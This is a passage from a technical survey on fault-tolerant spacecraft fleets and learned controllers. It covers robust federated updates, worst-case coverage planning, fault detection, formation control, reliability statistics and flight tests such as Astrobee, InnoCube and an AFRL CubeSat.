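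As with two sensors that disagree, a better filter cannot fix this from the numbers alone, because a faulty satellite could send the same −4.

When satellites share a control policy, the filter could discard the proposal from the damaged one. Suppose four healthy satellites propose almost no change to the strength of their wheel commands, while a fifth, whose wheel produces half its normal torque, proposes doubling it. The filter removes the only proposal based on experience of a fault. Plain averaging would raise every satellite's commands by about 20 per cent, which is wrong for the healthy satellites and far too little for the damaged one.

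One option is to train more than one model. *FedOrbit* gives different parts of the constellation personalized models, and *Decentralized Clustered Federated Learning for Cellular Traffic Forecasting over LEO Constellations* (2026) groups satellites into clusters. The latter notes that earlier decentralized schemes for satellites, including one designed against Byzantine members, typically aim for one model shared by all. Within a cluster, honest updates are similar again, so a robust rule works as intended. But smaller groups tolerate fewer faults. A median over 21 satellites can withstand ten faulty ones, while in a cluster of three, two are enough to control the result, so an attacker who can choose which cluster to join needs only two satellites.

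Evidence about the sender can also help. *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026), a survey, cites a scheme that considers each satellite's reputation, though a satellite with a good record can still fail or be taken over by an intruder. Elmahallawy and Akbarfam use a blockchain, a shared record that members can't secretly rewrite, for fleets whose satellites belong to several companies. They report that training across companies converged up to 30 hours sooner than with a single company's satellites, but this measures the benefit of cooperation, not resistance to false updates. A blockchain can prove who sent an update and that nobody altered it afterwards, but a satellite with a broken sensor can still sign bad updates correctly.

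The fleet can test control policy updates more directly by running each one in a simulator, on a model of the healthy satellite and on models with listed faults, such as half the normal torque. An update that improves the half-torque case but harms the healthy one probably comes from a damaged satellite, and the fleet can keep it for a separate policy. The fleet should discard any update that makes every case worse, regardless of who sent it. An attacker who knows the simulated cases can still design an update that fails only in other cases.

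## Finishing a fleet's task after losing a member

Filtering and voting protect a fleet's shared values, but they don't complete a failed member's work. If one of five spacecraft inspecting a damaged satellite fails, the other four may agree on every shared value and still never photograph the side assigned to the fifth.

Let f(S) be the value of a plan S, for instance the number of points on the damaged satellite that at least one craft photographs. If the craft in a set B fail, f(S \ B) remains. A fleet degrades gracefully if its designers can prove a minimum q for what remains after the worst loss of up to F members:

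f(S \ B) ≥ q for every B with at most F members

The phrase means little without F and q, because every fleet meets the condition with q = 0.

### Three craft and twelve points

Suppose three craft inspect a satellite with twelve points of interest. Eight are on its open surface, and two are in each of two recesses. A craft on a wide orbit sees all eight open points, while one on a narrow orbit sees only the two in one recess. The table gives the number of points covered.

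| Plan | No loss | Worst loss of one | Worst loss of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One craft on the wide orbit, one at each recess | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Two on the wide orbit, one at a recess | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| All three on the wide orbit | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The plan that covers the most points when all three craft work covers the fewest after one is lost, and the best plan changes again when F is 2. Preparing for the worst case lowers average coverage. If each craft fails independently with a probability of 5 per cent, the first plan covers 11.4 points on average and the worst-case plan only 9.9.

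The fleet can also rearrange itself after a loss. If the wide-orbit craft in the first plan fails, one of the others can take its place, which brings coverage back to at least 10. The figure of 4 then applies only until the replacement arrives. Whether the first plan is acceptable depends on how much time and fuel the move takes.

### Choosing a plan for a larger fleet

Five craft and 100 candidate orbits give about 75 million possible plans, and each has to be checked against every possible loss. *Resilient Monotone Submodular Maximization* (Tzoumas, Gatsis and colleagues, 2017) gives a much faster method. It applies when an extra member never lowers f and adds less to it the more members there already are, as happens when the craft have overlapping views.

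The method first selects the F members with the highest individual value and treats them as lost. It then fills the remaining places one at a time, each time choosing the member that adds most to the others chosen in this second stage. In the example with F = 1, it puts one craft on the wide orbit, a second on the same orbit because the first is treated as lost, and a third at a recess. This is the second plan in the table, and no plan does better after one loss.

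The theorem guarantees that what remains is at least this fraction of the best possible:

max(1 − κ, 1/(F + 1)) · (1 − e^(−κ))/κ

The curvature κ measures how much members can replace one another. It is 0 when no member duplicates another's contribution and 1 when the others can fully replace some member. For F = 1, the guaranteed fraction approaches 100 per cent as κ falls to 0, and it is 39 per cent at κ = 0.5 and 32 per cent at κ = 1. In the example κ is 1, so the theorem guarantees only 2.5 points, although the method achieves 8. *Resilient Active Information Gathering with Mobile Robots* (2018) proves similar bounds for robots that keep moving while they gather information.

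The fraction compares the plan with the best plan for surviving a loss, not with the fleet's performance before the loss. If every plan leaves only two points after a loss, a method that guarantees 100 per cent of the best still leaves two. Designers therefore also have to calculate q for the chosen plan.

### Orbits for five CubeSats

A Caltech study, *Resilient Multi-Agent Collaborative Spacecraft Inspection* (2022), applies this worst-case approach to small satellites in low Earth orbit. It builds on the kind of mission that Nakka, Hönig and colleagues (2021) describe in *Information-Based Guidance and Control Architecture for Multi-Spacecraft On-Orbit Inspection*. The inspectors fly on passive relative orbits, which are closed paths around the target that take no fuel to follow. The planner weighs the data they gather against the fuel they use to reach those orbits.

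The study's metric likewise combines information gain with control cost. Gupta, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Driven Fault Detection and Identification For Multi-Agent Spacecraft Systems*, give a formula for the information part in a mission of the same type. Each point starts with an uncertainty (variance) w, and craft i measures it with variance σᵢ, which grows with the square of the distance. The remaining uncertainty is

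1 / (1/w + 1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂ + …)

If w and every σ are 1, one observer reduces the uncertainty to 0.5, two to 0.33 and three to 0.25. Losing one of three observers raises the uncertainty by 0.08, while losing the only observer raises it by 0.5. Under the formula, overlap therefore reduces uncertainty, but each additional craft reduces it by less.

The Caltech algorithm samples sets of formation orbits, evaluates each set under the failure of the ℓ craft whose loss hurts the inspection most, and assigns the craft accordingly. Its computing time grows only linearly with the number of craft and orbits, so a fleet could replan on board. The study claims guaranteed graceful degradation under these worst-case failures and tests the method in simulation with five CubeSats. The search can establish how the chosen set performs after the worst loss, but because it only samples the possible sets, it can't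 rule out a better one. The result also depends on the accuracy of the model of what each camera sees.

### Survivors that can still talk

The remaining craft also have to coordinate. If three craft communicate in a line and the middle one fails, the other two may still have excellent views but no way to divide the work. *Failure-Resilient Multi-Robot Coordination with k-Connectivity Constrained Submodular Maximization* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a network that stays connected after losing any F members. For three craft to stay connected after one loss, every pair needs a direct link.

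The algorithm follows the same two stages as before but rejects any move that would break this condition. If no move passes, the robot stays where it is. A fleet that starts with enough links therefore always ends with enough. This restriction reduces coverage, because the robots must spread out to get good views but stay close to keep their short-range links. The performance bound includes a factor ρ between 0 and 1 to account for this reduction.

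The condition applies only at the end of each planned movement, so robots may lose contact on the way. That suits ground robots that drive somewhere and stop. Inspection spacecraft on relative orbits never stop, so their designers would have to check the communication links around the whole orbit.

### Detecting a fault from the task score

A fleet can respond to a loss only after noticing it, and a failing craft may still answer every message. Gupta and colleagues look for such faults in the inspection score. Software predicts how much each craft's contribution should change over an interval, and compares this with what happened:

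r = actual change / predicted change

An alarm follows when r differs from 1 by more than a threshold, which the software recalculates as the craft's view changes.

In the paper's worked example, two craft move along a line. A fault makes one of them move 0.15 units instead of 0.10, so r is 1.5. In another case, a camera retains 70 per cent of its sensitivity, and r is given as 0.7. The paper concludes that actuator and camera faults are easy to tell apart. But a weak thruster that moves the craft only 0.07 units also gives an r of 0.7, so r alone cannot distinguish that fault from the camera fault.

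The value for the camera also depends on a simplification. It ignores that a worse camera leaves more uncertainty about every point, so each step towards the point removes more of it. With this effect included, r in the example is about 1.2 for both the craft with the bad camera and its healthy partner. The simplification matters little when most of the information about a point comes from elsewhere, as in a larger fleet.

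The chapter also aims to recognise faults in state sensors, which measure a craft's own position and attitude, but its simulations don't test these faults separately. They may be the hardest to find, because a craft that calculates its score from a false attitude estimate, as Hitomi's software would have, can report a perfect score while its camera points into space. A neighbour's measurements would distinguish the three types of fault. A craft with a bad camera is on its planned path and pointing the right way. One with a weak actuator is off the plan, and its own sensors show this. One with a faulty state sensor is off the plan while its own sensors show it on course.

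Gupta and colleagues simulated four fault scenarios in a fleet of five, with nine faulty craft in total. The method detected eight of them and raised no false alarms. It flagged seven within 300 seconds, some of them immediately, but in one run it took about 1,100 seconds to flag one craft and missed another. Their conclusion that the method consistently detects faults within 100 to 200 seconds is too favourable. Each craft also sends its score to the central computer only after two orbits, about three hours, so the delay before the fleet can react may be much longer.

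In one run, two cameras failed and the fleet's total score hardly changed. Overlapping views protect the task but also hide the fault in the total score, so the method scores each craft separately.

According to their theorem, an alarm proves a fault. The theorem assumes a limit on how far a healthy craft's score departs from the prediction, but applies that limit to the ratio r. If normal departures reach 0.01 and the predicted change is 0.05, r can be off by 0.2 without any fault, yet the theorem would permit a threshold of 0.02. Dividing the limit by the predicted change fixes the error.

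### Holding a formation when links fail

Some tasks need more than separate views. Craft that form one large instrument must hold their places relative to a leader that not all of them can hear. Each follower then estimates the leader's position from its neighbours' estimates. *Adaptive Distributed Observer-based Model Predictive Control for Multi-agent Formation* (2024) proves a bound on the error of such estimates:

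error ≤ mismatch / λ

The mismatch measures how far the followers' estimates differ from those of their neighbours and the leader. The number λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the links. If three followers all receive the leader's signal directly, λ is 1, and a mismatch of 1 metre means an error of at most 1 metre. If they form a chain in which only the first receives it, λ is 0.198 and the error can reach 5 metres. A fault that halves the strength of every link in the chain doubles that error to 10 metres. If the chain breaks, λ is zero and the mismatch no longer limits the error.

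Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and Dalian University of Technology combine a similar observer with learning in *Resilient Predefined-Time Neuroadaptive Control for Spacecraft Formation* (2026). The observer reconstructs the leader's position and attitude by a deadline the designer sets in advance, even when links fail. A neural network whose weights change in flight handles unknown forces. The controller treats a failure of this learning as a fault, and it cancels outside disturbances only when they are harmful, since some push the craft the right way. The paper reports a Lyapunov proof of global stability, simulations, and ground experiments on hardware. Like the observer bound above, such a proof cannot help a follower that receives no information about the leader.

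*Collaborative Spacecraft Servicing Under Partial Feedback Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks* (Nino, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a fleet without a leader. Its servicing craft approach a defunct satellite. Each measures only its neighbours' relative positions and part of its own position relative to the satellite, and none measures velocity. On each craft, a network with 103 weights and no prior training learns the difference between the satellite's unknown motion and the craft's own. The update law is the adaptive kind described earlier, with an added term that draws each craft's weights towards those of its neighbours. This term is plain averaging, so it does not filter out false weights sent by a member.

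The proof shows that the errors shrink exponentially to within a fixed bound. It assumes that the network of links is connected and never changes, the satellite's position and speed stay within known limits, and the craft start close enough with suitable controller settings. It also requires what Nino and colleagues call trackability, meaning that the craft's measurements of the satellite together cover all three directions.

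Trackability gives a simple test for the loss of a member. If three craft each measure a different direction, losing any of them leaves one direction unmeasured. If one measures x and y, another y and z, and the third z and x, any two still cover all three directions. Designers can repeat this check for every set of F losses, and also check that the remaining links connect the fleet. If both checks pass, the proof would apply again to the surviving craft, provided they are still within its permitted starting region.

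In the simulation, six craft started 2.5 to 5 kilometres away and came within about 5 metres of the target position after 200 seconds. Nino and colleagues consider this precise enough to begin servicing. However, all six craft have the satellite itself as their target position, and the controller has no rule against collisions. The simulated satellite has a cross-section of 1,000 square metres, the area of a disc with an 18-metre radius. Velocity estimates were still off by about 5 metres per second. Covering 5 kilometres and stopping within 200 seconds also requires an acceleration of at least 0.5 m/s², fifty times the docking craft's braking acceleration. No craft or link failed in the simulation, so it shows that the learning works in a fleet without failures.

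### Policies that learn together

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several policies train in the same simulator and usually share one reward. Each policy adapts to how the others behave during training.

Suppose two craft must photograph the left and right sides of a satellite, and each side earns 100 points. During training, craft A learns to photograph the left side and craft B the right. Nothing in the reward encourages A to photograph the right side, so if B fails in flight, A finishes the left and stops. The right side is also missed if operators replace B with a working craft that learned to photograph the left in another training run. Both craft then photograph the left side, and the team earns 100 points instead of 200.

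Designers can make B fail in some of the training runs. Say that checking B's side costs A 10 points, and photographing it costs another 20. If B fails in a share p of the runs, the average rewards are

habit: 200 − 100p
checking: 190 − 20p

Checking earns more reward than not checking only when the failure rate, p, exceeds 12.5 per cent. If the simulator uses a realistic rate of 2 per cent, training still favours not checking. To train controllers that check, designers therefore have to simulate failures far more often than they expect them to occur.

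A hostile partner reports that its side is finished when it isn't. The same arithmetic applies, but too much hostility in training also does harm. If B lies in more than half of the runs, A does best by photographing both sides every time without checking. A then duplicates all of B's work when B is honest. A policy trained only with hostile partners can learn to protect itself by ignoring its team. Training has to include healthy, dead and hostile partners, and the healthy ones have to vary enough that A can't rely on any single habit.

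Published tests of jointly trained spacecraft seem to have concentrated on healthy teams, and even how to reward such teams is still a research question. *Simulation Based Reward Function Validation for Multi-Agent On Orbit Inspection* (Quinn, Gopu and colleagues, 2026) addresses it for groups of inspection craft. The closest results on training with failures come from Castan and Olivarez-Mendez's work on a single floating platform, where the critic received the true thruster fault during training. A team could be trained the same way, with a critic that receives the list of failed partners. It is unknown whether this would work as well, because a failed spacecraft, unlike a dead thruster, can mislead the others or get in their way.

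### The dead craft is still there

All the coverage bounds above treat a lost member as if it had vanished. In orbit it becomes an obstacle that nobody controls. If it dies with a speed error of Δv along its orbit, each lap of duration T carries it away from its planned place by

3 · T · Δv

In a 95-minute orbit, an error of 1 millimetre per second in a craft's speed makes it drift 17 metres per lap, or about 260 metres a day. Suppose the craft's path around the satellite it is inspecting reaches 200 metres ahead and behind, in the same plane as the orbit. After about 12 laps, or 19 hours, that path passes through the satellite. Designers can avoid this by tilting the path sideways, so that the craft is never directly ahead of or behind the satellite. A drift along the orbit then carries the craft past the satellite instead of into it.

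The other spacecraft also need an estimate of the dead craft's position. An uncertainty of 0.1 millimetres per second in its speed adds 1.7 metres to the uncertainty in its position each orbit, and the zone the others must avoid grows with it. That zone may cover the orbit planned for a replacement.

### When each craft is safe and the fleet is not

Guaranteeing each craft's performance does not give the fleet an equally strong guarantee. If each of six craft independently has a 99 per cent chance of completing its part, the chance that all six do so is 94 per cent. That loss is easy to calculate, but a worse problem arises when each guarantee depends on an assumption about the other craft.

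Two craft fly towards each other, 50 metres apart, and each can accelerate or brake at 0.01 m/s². The speed that a safety filter may allow depends on what it assumes about the other craft:

| Assumption about the other craft | Safe speed for each |
|---|---|
| It stands still | 1.00 m/s |
| It brakes as soon as it must | 0.71 m/s |
| It may fail and coast | 0.50 m/s |
| It may accelerate towards this one | none |

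Under the first assumption, each filter is correct for a craft approaching a fixed obstacle. If both craft fly at 1 m/s, both filters command full braking at 50 metres, but the craft still collide at a combined speed of 1.4 m/s.

Assume-guarantee reasoning makes such assumptions explicit. Each craft has a contract of the form "if the others do A, this craft does G", and designers check that the other craft's guarantees imply A. For the two craft, the contract would be that each brakes in time if the other does, which permits a speed of 0.71 m/s.

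Rules that make each craft's behavior depend on the other's can be circular. Two craft that both exceed the limit without braking still satisfy the rule "each craft brakes if the other does", because neither condition is met. Designers avoid this by requiring each craft to brake in the next second if the other has complied up to now. If both start within the limit, both comply in the first second, therefore in the second, and so on.

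The chain ends when one craft breaks its part of the contract. If its brakes fail when the two craft are 50 metres apart and each is approaching at 0.71 m/s, they collide at 1 m/s even if the other brakes, reverses and accelerates away. The contract did not cover this case, so only the craft that could no longer comply violated it. To cover one failure, each craft has to assume less about the other and fly at 0.50 m/s. No speed is safe on a straight line if one craft's thrusters push it towards its neighbour at full strength, because the two have equal thrust.

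In a larger fleet, the effects of a failure can spread. A craft that dodges a failed neighbour may leave the lane its contract with a third craft requires it to stay in, and the third then has to move too. Designers can limit this by ranking the craft, so that each gives way to those above it and relies only on their commitments. A failed craft moves to the top of the ranking, and the rest assume only that it coasts. The failure then affects only craft whose contracts depended on the failed one.

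The count F in the coverage bound has to include these craft. In the example with three inspectors, the second plan keeps eight points after any single loss because two craft share the wide orbit. If one of them fails and its drift forces the other to leave that orbit, the fleet loses two observers to one fault and keeps only two points.

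## Measuring resilience in simulation and in flight

A resilience proof applies to a model of the spacecraft, so engineers also test how a particular controller copes with faults. They first decide what to record, then damage a simulated spacecraft thousands of times or fly the controller in orbit.

### Survival, performance and recovery time

The survival rate is the fraction of flights with a fault that end without irreversible harm, such as a collision or an empty battery. Retained performance is the average score with the fault divided by the average score without it. Recovery time is the time from the start of the fault until the craft regains a stated level of function and holds it.

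Suppose a wheel loses half its torque in each of 100 simulated flights of an imaging satellite, and the satellite survives 95 of them. It averages 60 images per flight across all 100, compared with 80 when healthy, so it keeps 75 per cent of its performance. If it took no images in the five flights in which it was lost, it averaged 63 in the other 95. A team that leaves out the five losses would therefore report 79 per cent.

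The ratio can also favour a poor controller. A controller that scores 50 on a healthy craft and 45 on a damaged one keeps 90 per cent of its score, while one that scores 100 and 60 keeps only 60 per cent, although it does better in both conditions. Authors should therefore report both scores as well as the ratio.

Average recovery times leave out the flights that never recover. If 80 satellites recover in about a minute and 15 survive without ever recovering, the average is still about a minute. The share that recovers by a deadline T is more useful, because it has the form of a probabilistic resilience claim.

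Recovery time also depends on how long the craft must hold the regained level. Djebko and colleagues count InnoCube as settled once the errors on all three axes have stayed below 1 degree for 15 seconds. In one manoeuvre, the satellite's original controller passed this test, but the roll error later grew to 2.6 degrees. With a longer holding time, the same manoeuvre would have counted as slower or as a failure.

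Different measures can rank the same controllers differently. In a docking simulation from 2026, a learned policy captured its target in 78.7 per cent of episodes, while a classical controller captured it every time but broke limits more often. Choosing between them requires knowing how often each captured the target without breaking a limit. That figure is at most 78.7 per cent for the learned policy, and the classical controller's could be higher or lower.

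### What a perfect record proves

The 3/n rule used earlier has a short derivation. Let p be the chance that a flight fails. The chance that n independent flights all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were larger, a perfect record would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. With 95 per cent confidence, 300 flights without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 1 per cent, and 30,000 support one below 0.01 per cent. One failure in 300 raises the bound to 1.6 per cent, and two raise it to 2.1 per cent.

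A simulator that runs a hundred times faster than real time can complete 30,000 ten-minute manoeuvres in 50 hours, while flight hardware would take 208 days. Teams therefore have to get most of their statistics from simulation, which doesn't reproduce the hardware's unexpected behaviour.

The count starts again whenever the team changes the controller. Choosing among several policies causes a similar problem. Suppose ten policies each fail in 3 per cent of flights, and each flies 100 times. Any given policy has a 5 per cent chance of completing all its flights without a failure, but there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will do so. A team that picks a policy for its perfect record should test it again on new flights before claiming a bound.

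The bound holds only for the simulator's mix of faults. Suppose a policy always fails when a valve sticks, and the simulator includes a stuck valve in 1 per cent of flights. The policy still has a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 simulated flights in a row. If stuck valves account for half of all faults in orbit, the policy will fail in at least half of the faults it meets there.

A designer who can bound the mismatch between fault rates in the simulator and in orbit can still bound the failure rate in orbit. If no fault is more than 20 times as common in orbit as in the simulator, and the simulator is otherwise accurate, the failure rate in orbit is at most 20 times the simulated rate. A bound of 1 per cent in simulation then becomes 20 per cent in orbit. This method gives no bound if the simulator never draws a fault that can occur in orbit.

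Testing each listed fault separately avoids the question of what proportions to mix the faults in. For a list of 40 faults, 300 successful flights per fault, with no failures, bound each failure rate at 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but each of the 40 bounds has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. For 95 per cent confidence in all of them together, each fault needs about 665 successful flights, or roughly 27,000 in total.

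### Searching for rare failures

Plain random testing wastes most of its trials on flights that were never in danger. Suppose a thruster weakens in one docking flight in 1,000, and the craft hits the port in 2 per cent of those flights. Then one flight in 50,000 ends in a collision, and 10,000 random trials have an 82 per cent chance of containing no collisions.

Importance sampling makes the fault more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. If half of the 10,000 flights have a weak thruster, about 100 of them end in a collision. The fault is 500 times as common as in reality, so each collision counts as 1/500 of one. This gives the correct rate of 0.2 collisions in 10,000 flights, with an error of about 10 per cent. The method works well only if the designer already knows which faults are dangerous. If the designer makes the wrong fault more common, the simulator may produce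 no failures, and the estimate will be misleadingly low.

Splitting does not need this knowledge, but it needs a measure of how close each flight comes to failure. For docking, this can be the distance left over after an emergency stop. Suppose one flight in ten comes within 20 metres of failure. The simulator copies those flights at the moment they cross the 20-metre mark and continues each copy with new random disturbances. If one copy in ten reaches 10 metres, one in ten of those reaches 5, and one in ten of those collides, the collision rate is

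0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per cent

Four levels of 1,000 simulated flights each can estimate this rate to within about a fifth, at best. Plain trials would need more than 250,000 flights for the same accuracy. The method is weak on failures without warning signs, such as a software error that reverses the thrust while the craft has plenty of room.

An engineer can also search directly for the worst case, without using probabilities. An optimizer varies when the fault begins, how severe it is and how the disturbances behave, and keeps the changes that reduce the craft's margin. The trained opponents described earlier can also run this search. Every collision found this way is a real failure of the policy in that simulator, and the engineer can replay it after each change to the network. A search that finds no collisions is only weak evidence that the policy is safe. Unlike 300 random successes,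 it gives no bound on the failure rate, because the optimizer may have missed the conditions that cause a collision.

### A scheduler that had never met a fault

*Fault Resilience of Reinforcement-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling* reports the most systematic simulation of faults in a learned spacecraft policy. Nagano and Schaub trained the policy without faults to schedule tasks for a 330-kilogram Earth-observation satellite, then tested it with a range of faults. At each decision, the policy chooses among charging the battery, unloading the reaction wheels and photographing one of the next 32 targets. A conventional controller turns the satellite.

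The satellite has a wheel on each axis and a fourth wheel tilted equally towards all three. A test flight lasts three orbits, or almost five hours, and fails if the battery runs empty or a wheel reaches its top speed. Nagano and Schaub tested each fault in 50 flights at each of seven target densities. They used the same random starting conditions for every fault, so differences in results between faults do not come from easier starting conditions.

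When the satellite lost control of any wheel, it kept less than about a third of its reward, because most of its attempts to photograph a target failed. Losing the wheel for turning across the track, or the one for turning along it, also reduced survival, because the satellite often failed to turn its panels to the Sun. The table shows the effect of partial faults. All the wheel faults in it affect the across-track wheel.

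| Fault | Little effect | Survival falls sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Limited wheel power | Above 5 watts | At 0.01 watts or less |
| Extra wheel friction | Below 100 times normal | At 400 times normal |
| Reduced battery capacity | Above 90 per cent | At 40 per cent or less |
| Wheel-speed sensor dead or stuck | Small loss in both cases | Not observed |

Two of these thresholds have little to do with the policy. Normal friction in the wheel is 0.5 millinewton-metres, and 400 times that is 200 millinewton-metres, the largest torque the motor can deliver. At that point the wheel can hardly turn, whatever the policy outputs. The speed sensor matters little because the conventional controller commands torques rather than speeds.

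The battery threshold seems to come from the satellite's shield, which, like the docking filter with weak brakes, protects only the satellite it was designed for. The shield forces the satellite to charge when the battery falls below 25 per cent, which is 40 watt-hours on the healthy 160-watt-hour battery. That leaves ample reserve for a 36-minute passage through the Earth's shadow. The satellite's basic systems draw 20 watts, or about 12 watt-hours per passage, and every turn uses more. If the shield's trigger level shrinks with the battery, it is 16 watt-hours at 40 per cent capacity and 12 at 30 per cent. A satellite that enters the shadow with so little charge can run out before it returns to sunlight. In the simulations, at least 98 per cent of the failures at these capacities occurred in shadow.

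Nagano and Schaub report survival relative to that of the healthy satellite, which also failed in some flights. A value of 100 per cent therefore means that a faulty satellite survived at least as often as the healthy one, and it does not support a 3/n bound, which assumes no failures. All the faults were present from the start, so the study measures survival and performance but not recovery time.

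Nagano and Schaub compared several remedies in a follow-up, *Enhancing Fault Resilience in RL-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling*. Training with faults substantially improved performance after the loss of a wheel. For milder faults, telling the policy about the fault helped further without reducing performance when the satellite was healthy, although this assumes a detector that identifies the fault correctly. They also found that a policy trained on many faults may adapt to the common ones and neglect rare but critical ones. An average score hides this, so the test report needs a separate score for each fault.

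### A robot inside the space station

*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the first flight, which took place inside the International Space Station on 27 May 2025. A team from the US Naval Research Laboratory flew a learned policy on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot, 30 centimetres on a side, that moves around the station using electric fans. The policy replaced Astrobee's standard controller and commanded force and torque in all directions.

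A companion paper, *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025), describes the training. The network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Training started with one fixed half-metre move, and the targets and the robot's mass gradually became more varied over 22 levels. In the training simulator, the finished policy came within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its target in 92 per cent of cases. A policy trained without this gradual increase in variation did so in less than 10 per cent. When the team varied the 9-kilogram robot's mass by up to 100 per cent either way, far more than in training, the flown policy still succeeded in 89 per cent of cases.

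The team had about seven minutes on the station and completed eight manoeuvres. Astrobee undocked, turned 20 degrees one way and back, moved half a metre and approached its dock. The first docking attempt failed. When the position error passed a preset threshold, software on the robot switched from the policy to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator started another approach, and this time the policy docked the robot, even though the radio link dropped out.

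This is the switch to a backup controller described earlier, and it worked in flight after an unplanned failure. However, the recovery was only partly automatic, since the switch made the robot safe but a person decided to try again. The conditions were also gentle because Astrobee can wait anywhere in a cabin full of air, unlike a craft close to a docking port in orbit.

Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they suspect an error in the robot's estimate of its own position, related to the station's movement. The standard controller, which served as the backup, relies on the same estimate. If the error had persisted, the backup would have held the robot in the wrong place, so the switch may have succeeded partly because the error passed.

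One failure in eight manoeuvres is also unsurprising, because a policy that succeeds in 92 per cent of simulated cases has a 49 per cent chance of failing at least once in eight, even if the simulator is perfect. The flight therefore provides little evidence on whether the policy is less reliable in space than in simulation. If we treat the eight different manoeuvres as equivalent trials, we can conclude only that the failure rate is below 47 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

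The policy was also less accurate than the controller it replaced. When undocking on the station, it stopped short of the half-metre mark, though within the 10-centimetre tolerance. The team compared that manoeuvre with a simulated run of the standard controller. It did not test faulty fans, and it lists recovery from a thruster failure as future work.

### InnoCube and the missing seconds

InnoCube first ran a learned controller on 30 October 2025. The satellite turned to its target in 114 seconds and stayed within 0.7 degrees for the rest of the test. Shortly before the test, operators had capped the wheels' speed and torque well below the values used in training. The network worked under these caps, and Djebko and colleagues then trained it further with the new limits.

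In December the team flew the retrained network through a series of seven manoeuvres, one every two minutes. They then simulated the same series, starting from the attitude and turning rates recorded in orbit. Comparing the two gives a direct measure of the gap between simulation and flight. They also flew a corresponding series with the original spring-and-damper controller. The table gives the time to settle within 1 degree, in seconds. A dash means the controller did not settle before the next manoeuvre.

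| Manoeuvre | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, simulated | 14 | 38 | 38 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 36 |
| Network, in orbit | 44 | 92 | 66 | 44 | 96 | 74 | 44 |
| Original controller, in orbit | – | – | 66 | – | 72 | 74 | – |

The final accuracy carried over from the simulator, but the network took longer to settle, averaging 66 seconds in orbit and 34 in simulation. A second series with six different turns had a similar ratio. Djebko and colleagues judge the transfer by final accuracy, because disturbances and timing uncertainties make the approach to the target hard to repeat in orbit. For a resilience claim, the approach matters just as much, because a guarantee of settling within 60 seconds would have held in all seven simulated manoeuvres but only three of the seven real ones.

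The reaction wheels probably caused most of the delay. They have a dead time of up to about 20 seconds after power-on, which can delay only the first manoeuvre of a series because the wheels stay on afterwards. In one flight, the wheels started one after another while the satellite was turning at 6 degrees per second, and the network still settled it in 58 seconds. The wheels also responded unreliably at low speeds. On 8 December, one wheel twice failed to respond to commands for several seconds and then jumped in speed. The satellite could not hold its target during that time and took 132 seconds to settle.

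None of this was in the simulator, so InnoCube provides some unplanned evidence of fault tolerance. But the wheels always recovered by themselves, and the network only had to remain stable until they did, so the flights provide no evidence about a wheel that stays weak or dead. Even for conditions like those in December, 13 successes are only enough to bound the failure rate at 21 per cent, and that bound assumes independent trials, which manoeuvres flown minutes apart on the same satellite hardly are.

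The reported error of less than 1 degree is the difference between the target and the satellite's own estimate of its attitude. The team set the starting attitude in software and then added up gyroscope readings, without using a Sun sensor or star tracker. A leftover gyroscope error of 0.01 degrees per second would therefore turn the satellite by 9 degrees during a 15-minute test without changing the recorded error. This method is acceptable for testing the controller alone, which is how Djebko and colleagues present the test, but it does not measure where the satellite pointed.

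The flights also do not show that the network is better than classical control. The original controller settled within 1 degree in only five of its 13 manoeuvres, and within 2 degrees in all of them. But its designers had not tuned it for such precision because the original mission did not need it. A fair test would tune both controllers equally carefully for the same accuracy target.

### The safety cage

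A component called the Safety Cage supervised these flights. It limits the wheels' speed and torque, and a separate monitor checks telemetry against a set of rules, including the shutdown above 20 degrees per second mentioned earlier. After a shutdown, the wheels receive no commands and later lose power, and an operator must reset the system before the next test.

The limits on wheel speed rule out most dangerous rotation. If a wheel on one of the satellite's two slow-turning axes accelerates from rest to its limit of 1,500 revolutions per minute, the satellite reaches about 12 degrees per second. The satellite turns more than four times as easily about its long axis, so even the lower limit of 700 revolutions per minute there corresponds to 24 degrees per second. The wheel limit alone does not guarantee the 20-degree rule on that axis, so the satellite also needs the monitor.

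The monitor never had to act, which is a good sign for the controller but leaves the monitor untested in orbit. Tripping it deliberately, for instance by lowering the rate limit to 5 degrees per second for one manoeuvre, would test the whole chain from gyroscope to shutdown at little risk.

### Watching without intervening

On 28 July 2026, AFRL (2026) announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat. The laboratory said the network steered the satellite to its objective and avoided hazardous conditions within a single orbit, without human intervention. This may be the flight that Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues report in their framework for incremental testing.

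Two safety systems were on board. A watchdog detects when the network approaches situations outside its verified range, so that a backup can take over. Guardrails, AFRL's name for its safety filters, intervene near preset limits. Both ran in "shadow mode": they calculated their responses, but the network's commands went to the actuators unchanged.

Shadow mode is a sensible way to count false alarms, but it can't show that an intervention would have worked, because the satellite never follows the corrected command. From the first moment the filter would have intervened, the recorded flight differs from the one the satellite would have flown with the filter active. AFRL does not state whether either system would have intervened, and its announcement includes no pointing errors, settling times or number of trials. The announcement is evidence that a network steered the satellite, but it gives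 no basis for comparing the result with InnoCube.

A month later, Shield AI (2026) and its partners Sedaro and NOVI Space announced a test of higher-level decisions. Shield AI's Hivemind software ran on a NOVI satellite that led five simulated satellites in a constellation. Hivemind balanced imaging tasks, battery charge, pointing and spacecraft health. Sedaro's software, which can predict the effects of a decision with an onboard model, had to approve each command. In 24 hours the satellite carried out 189 approved commands.

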